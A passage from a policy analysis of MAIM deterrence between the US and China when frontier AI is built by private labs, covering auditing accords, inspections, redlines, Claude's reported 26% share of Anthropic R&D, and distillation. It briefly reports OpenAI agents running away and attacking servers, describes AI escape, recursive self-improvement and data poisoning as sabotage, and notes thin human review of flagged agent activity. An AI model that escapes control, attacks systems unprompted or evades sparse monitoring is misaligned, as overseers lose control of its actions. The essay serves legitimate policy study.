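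The first deadlines followed in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding" and says officials and company leaders agreed on the deadlines together.

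A company that missed one would be embarrassed but wouldn't break any law. Auditors could still reduce the ignorance that worries Rehman if their findings reach officials, not just the company's board. But the accord gives nobody the authority to order a halt.

If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, Washington already has more control over the labs than its public agreements suggest. But secret control does little for deterrence. Beijing has more reason to threaten Washington if it believes Washington can make the labs stop, and it may not know about a power the administration prefers to hide.

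### China's labs

There is much less evidence about China. Delaney offers only the brief judgement "somewhat accurate" and gives no example of Beijing ordering a lab to stop. Rehman refers to "more statist" adversaries but does not examine how much control the Chinese government has over any particular company. The assumption is reasonable to a point, because a one-party state has fewer independent courts and legislators that could obstruct such an order.

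Beijing would still have to want to order a lab to stop. Delaney observes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Officials who share that doubt could see no reason to stop a lab. Open release also makes control harder, because a government can't recall the copies of a model once a lab has published it. Rehman attributes recent advances in AI, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, largely to developers who published their models for others to build on.

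If Beijing does have more control over its labs than Washington does, the private-lab objection would weaken China's deterrent much more than America's. Beijing could respond to an American threat by ordering its labs to stop, while Washington, faced with a Chinese threat, might only be able to ask. MAIM would then mainly restrain China, so the deterrence would not be very mutual.

### What MAIM's authors have said

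Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025 answers several critics: Rehman and his RAND colleagues; Wildeford and Delaney; Abecassis; and Jason Ross Arnold. It discusses escalation, attribution, redlines and how well states can observe one another, but not whether a government can control its companies. Schmidt and Wang, who wrote the original paper with Hendrycks, did not sign the reply.

The omission matters most where Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They say that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that the threat is self-defence. This assumes that a state is pursuing dominance. If a company is instead racing for customers, and its government has tried and failed to restrain it, a rival state might still have good reason to attack, since an AI that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it. But the rival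 could no longer easily call the other country the aggressor.

Hendrycks came closer to the question on the Lawfare podcast in March 2025, before he and Khoja wrote their reply. He imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a big new Chinese project and asking how far American companies had got. Nobody would know, because the government had stopped requiring the companies to report. He proposed restoring reporting. Companies could at least tell the US government whatever they tell the European Union, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to obtain the information without waiting for Congress. He thought many companies would report voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the cryptography case.

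Hendrycks also hoped that countries would compete over robotics, AI chips and drones instead of racing to superintelligence. That substitute might appeal to a government, but it would appeal less to a lab whose whole business is building better models. Officials would learn through reporting that such a lab was about to start a recursion, but Hendrycks did not explain how they should stop it if it intended to go ahead.

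## Whether a rival can tell a company's project from a state's

Under reporting rules, Washington would learn what a lab was doing, but MAIM also requires that Beijing know. The rival must be able to identify a dangerous project for the threat of sabotage to restrain it, and other developers will be reassured only if they can expect to be left alone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use, so that nobody maims a datacenter that only runs a consumer service. They suggest that states use the threat of maiming to demand transparency, including inspections, from one another. A government that answers such a demand is vouching for companies whose work it may know little about.

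### One building, several kinds of work

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a datacenter can answer customers' questions, train the next model and run a military contract on the same chips, and satellite images don't show which it is doing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the US government might show restraint in competing over powerful AI, notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million. It also cites research describing a view of private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. An analyst in Beijing who held that view would see little point in distinguishing a company's project from the state's.

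The code and the instructions given to the machines would show what a datacenter was doing, but these are trade secrets. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs. It adds in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies. If Beijing asked Washington about a particular lab, Washington would mostly pass on what the lab had told it.

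Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways of misreading a rival in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A false positive treats ordinary activity as a threat. In his example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington concludes that it is surging towards superintelligence. A false negative misses a real advance. Commercial development makes both errors more likely. At least a dozen American labs are building frontier models, some of them across several sites, which leaves a rival with a lot to monitor. Companies also compete on cost, so they have reason to find methods that need fewer chips, and these methods hide progress from anyone counting chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of two American administrations with R1, a model that had cost considerably less than its American rivals.

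Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM doesn't create this problem. But MAIM's recommendations depend more on good information than a simple race does, because a state that only wants to go faster doesn't need to know what its rival's datacenters are for.

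### Whether private labs are easier to watch

Private labs may be easier to spy on than a secret state programme would be. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most companies' projects takes only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. They want labs to be secure against well-financed terrorists but think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They don't argue that private ownership makes MAIM more stable, and they expect a state project in the desert to be easy to see too. But a rival can learn more by reading researchers' messages, which reveal what they are working on, than from satellite images, which reveal only that the project exists.

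Arnold agrees that security at American labs is lax and that China has benefited. He thinks infiltrating Chinese labs is probably much harder, partly because the leading firms have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time. The models that Chinese companies publish openly make up for some of this difficulty, but they don't reveal what a lab is training next.

The advantage may not last even for China. When a lab fixes security flaws to protect its secrets from competitors, as Anthropic has begun to do on a large scale, it also shuts out foreign spies. To Beijing, a company improving its security for commercial reasons could look like a state hiding a national project. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies could deter thieves by announcing hidden backdoors in their models, truthfully or as a bluff. A rival that learned of such bluffs would have reason to doubt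 the companies' more reassuring statements too.

### Attacks by companies and on them

In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman worries about companies that "freelance" against foreign rivals in a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes such a story. An authoritarian state's spy drones approach a robotics company, which destroys them and then attacks drone facilities in the foreign country without permission. The company's own government is outraged and sends in the police. The story ends in far-fetched civil wars between companies and governments, but its opening raises a real difficulty. The foreign state has to decide whether the outrage is sincere, even though a government that had secretly ordered the attack would also claim to be outraged.

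AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible, because they can act without anyone's orders. If the targets of OpenAI's runaway agents had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to consider whether the American government or the company had directed them, or whether they had acted on their own.

Rehman also worries that a state could see the hacking of a private company's servers, or the poisoning of its data, as a serious provocation even in peacetime. MAIM puts the same acts near the bottom of its escalation ladder, where an attacker would mean them as a limited warning. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to maim to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads such a warning. But a company's engineers would receive it first, and they may fail to recognise it or to report it. The company might also go straight to the newspapers, and then a president would find it hard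 to treat the attack as minor.

### Declaring labs off limits

Rehman suggests that the United States publicly declare some private labs off limits in a conflict. It could also announce that its nuclear umbrella would cover certain core computing infrastructure in wartime, and add sensitive labs and datacenters to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure. He fears that without such a policy, private ownership leaves "a dangerous seam" in American deterrence.

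A declaration that listed companies are off-limits would settle whether an attack on one of them counted as an attack on the state. But MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining exposed to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes as its model the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences to preserve their mutual vulnerability, and it proposes a similar understanding against fortifying datacenters. The declaration would also protect a lab, by making an attack too dangerous rather than too difficult.

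Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can deter, since no rival seems interested in testing how destructive a cyberattack on American critical infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But if Washington extended that threat to cover attacks on frontier labs, it could also deter rivals from sabotaging the projects that MAIM relies on them being able to sabotage.

The conflict is smaller if the declaration is narrow. Rehman has war and crisis in mind, whereas MAIM's sabotage would mostly happen in peacetime, so a lab could be off limits to missiles and still exposed to hackers. Protection could also be conditional. The laws of war protect a hospital as long as nobody fights from it, and states could similarly spare datacenters that only serve customers and accept inspection. That would help rivals tell commercial projects from dangerous ones, but companies would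 have to keep customer services and training on separate machines, which they have little commercial reason to do. Blanket protection for the leading labs would weaken MAIM, and Beijing would see it as a sign that Washington regards them as national assets.

### Inspections and ambiguous redlines

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI inspectors, because human inspectors would remember any trade secrets they saw. An AI would examine code and commands on site and issue a short verdict, potentially revealing only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative and expect it to help mainly "in the far future", and Arnold objects that labs might pass critical thresholds before the tools exist.

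An inspection by human evaluators shows how far a lab might cooperate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they relied on redacted material. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues want, a verdict that doesn't reveal the code. But a reader has to trust METR, and Beijing has less reason than most to trust an American nonprofit. With an AI inspector, both governments would need to trust whoever had built it.

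Reaching a verdict also requires an agreed line. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the line need not be precise, since words like "reasonable" work well enough in law, and states can start with ambiguous redlines and clarify them through continuing dialogue. But they reject thresholds as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Ambiguous redlines work less well when the developer is a company. A firm unsure what "reasonable" means in a law can ask its lawyers, and eventually a court will rule, but a lab unsure about a Chinese redline has nobody to ask because the dialogue is between governments. The comparison to cyberattacks also makes ambiguity look more workable than it is, since everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while a recursion could begin with no outward sign. A vague redline might keep a cautious lab well short of it, but it lets a less cautious competitor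 argue that it hasn't crossed.

### Claude's 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership to full autonomy, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). When AI leads, it does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work that Anthropic measured with full autonomy.

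Taken literally, the redline is fully autonomous research, so the company had not reached it. The speedup was also smaller than the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since they call even a tenfold speedup a modest outcome for a recursion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR put recent progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.

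The margin is smaller than it sounds. Claude had led under 1% of the work in February, and Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The margin also depends on how much people actually supervise the work. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity for further checks each week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. People also oversee the work in other ways, but they could gradually do less of this without anyone announcing a change.

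Beijing could learn the figure from the news. IT之家 published its report 49 minutes after Campbell's article appeared, and 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) followed about an hour later. Checking the figure would be harder. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then had Claude study how staff did them and a separate Claude model grade the results. A foreign intelligence service that had broken into the company's Slack would have some of the same material and could attempt its own estimate, but it would learn nothing from this about OpenAI or Google.

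Even complete access might not produce agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If evaluators with inside access can be unsure whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a hostile government is unlikely to do better.

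The threat of sabotage could also make companies less open. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push states towards transparency, and a lab far below the redline would gain by proving that it is. But a lab approaching the redline would give rivals a reason to attack if it disclosed its progress. Anthropic released its figure voluntarily and could stop releasing such figures.

### Distillation and the incident channel

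In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors.

Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the state directs or controls it, or later adopts it as its own. Distillation by a company doesn't meet that test merely because the company is Chinese. States can still end up in a dispute well before the test is met. The dispute over distillation might have remained a disagreement about terms of service, but it became a matter for governments once US agencies made the accusation themselves.

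Distillation isn't the sort of conduct MAIM is meant to deter. It mostly helps a follower catch up, and a narrower gap makes an American strategic monopoly less likely, which should reassure Beijing. A lab's response to distillation is more dangerous than the distillation itself. An American lab that fed corrupted answers to accounts it suspected of distillation might think it was protecting its product. But Hendrycks and colleagues list data poisoning among the ways a state could sabotage a rival, and a Chinese company that found its training data corrupted could not easily tell whether a lab was protecting its product or a state was sabotaging the company's work.

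The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced that same month along with an AI dialogue between the two governments, could help in such a case. Washington could use it to say that it had not ordered the poisoning, or that an agent attacking Chinese servers had escaped from a test. Beijing might not believe this, but an early denial followed by visible action against the company would be more useful than saying nothing.

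The dialogue could also eventually produce a shared definition of a recursion or rules on distillation. But neither the dialogue nor the channel could establish what a private lab was doing. If Chinese officials asked whether a lab had begun a recursion, American officials would have to ask the lab.
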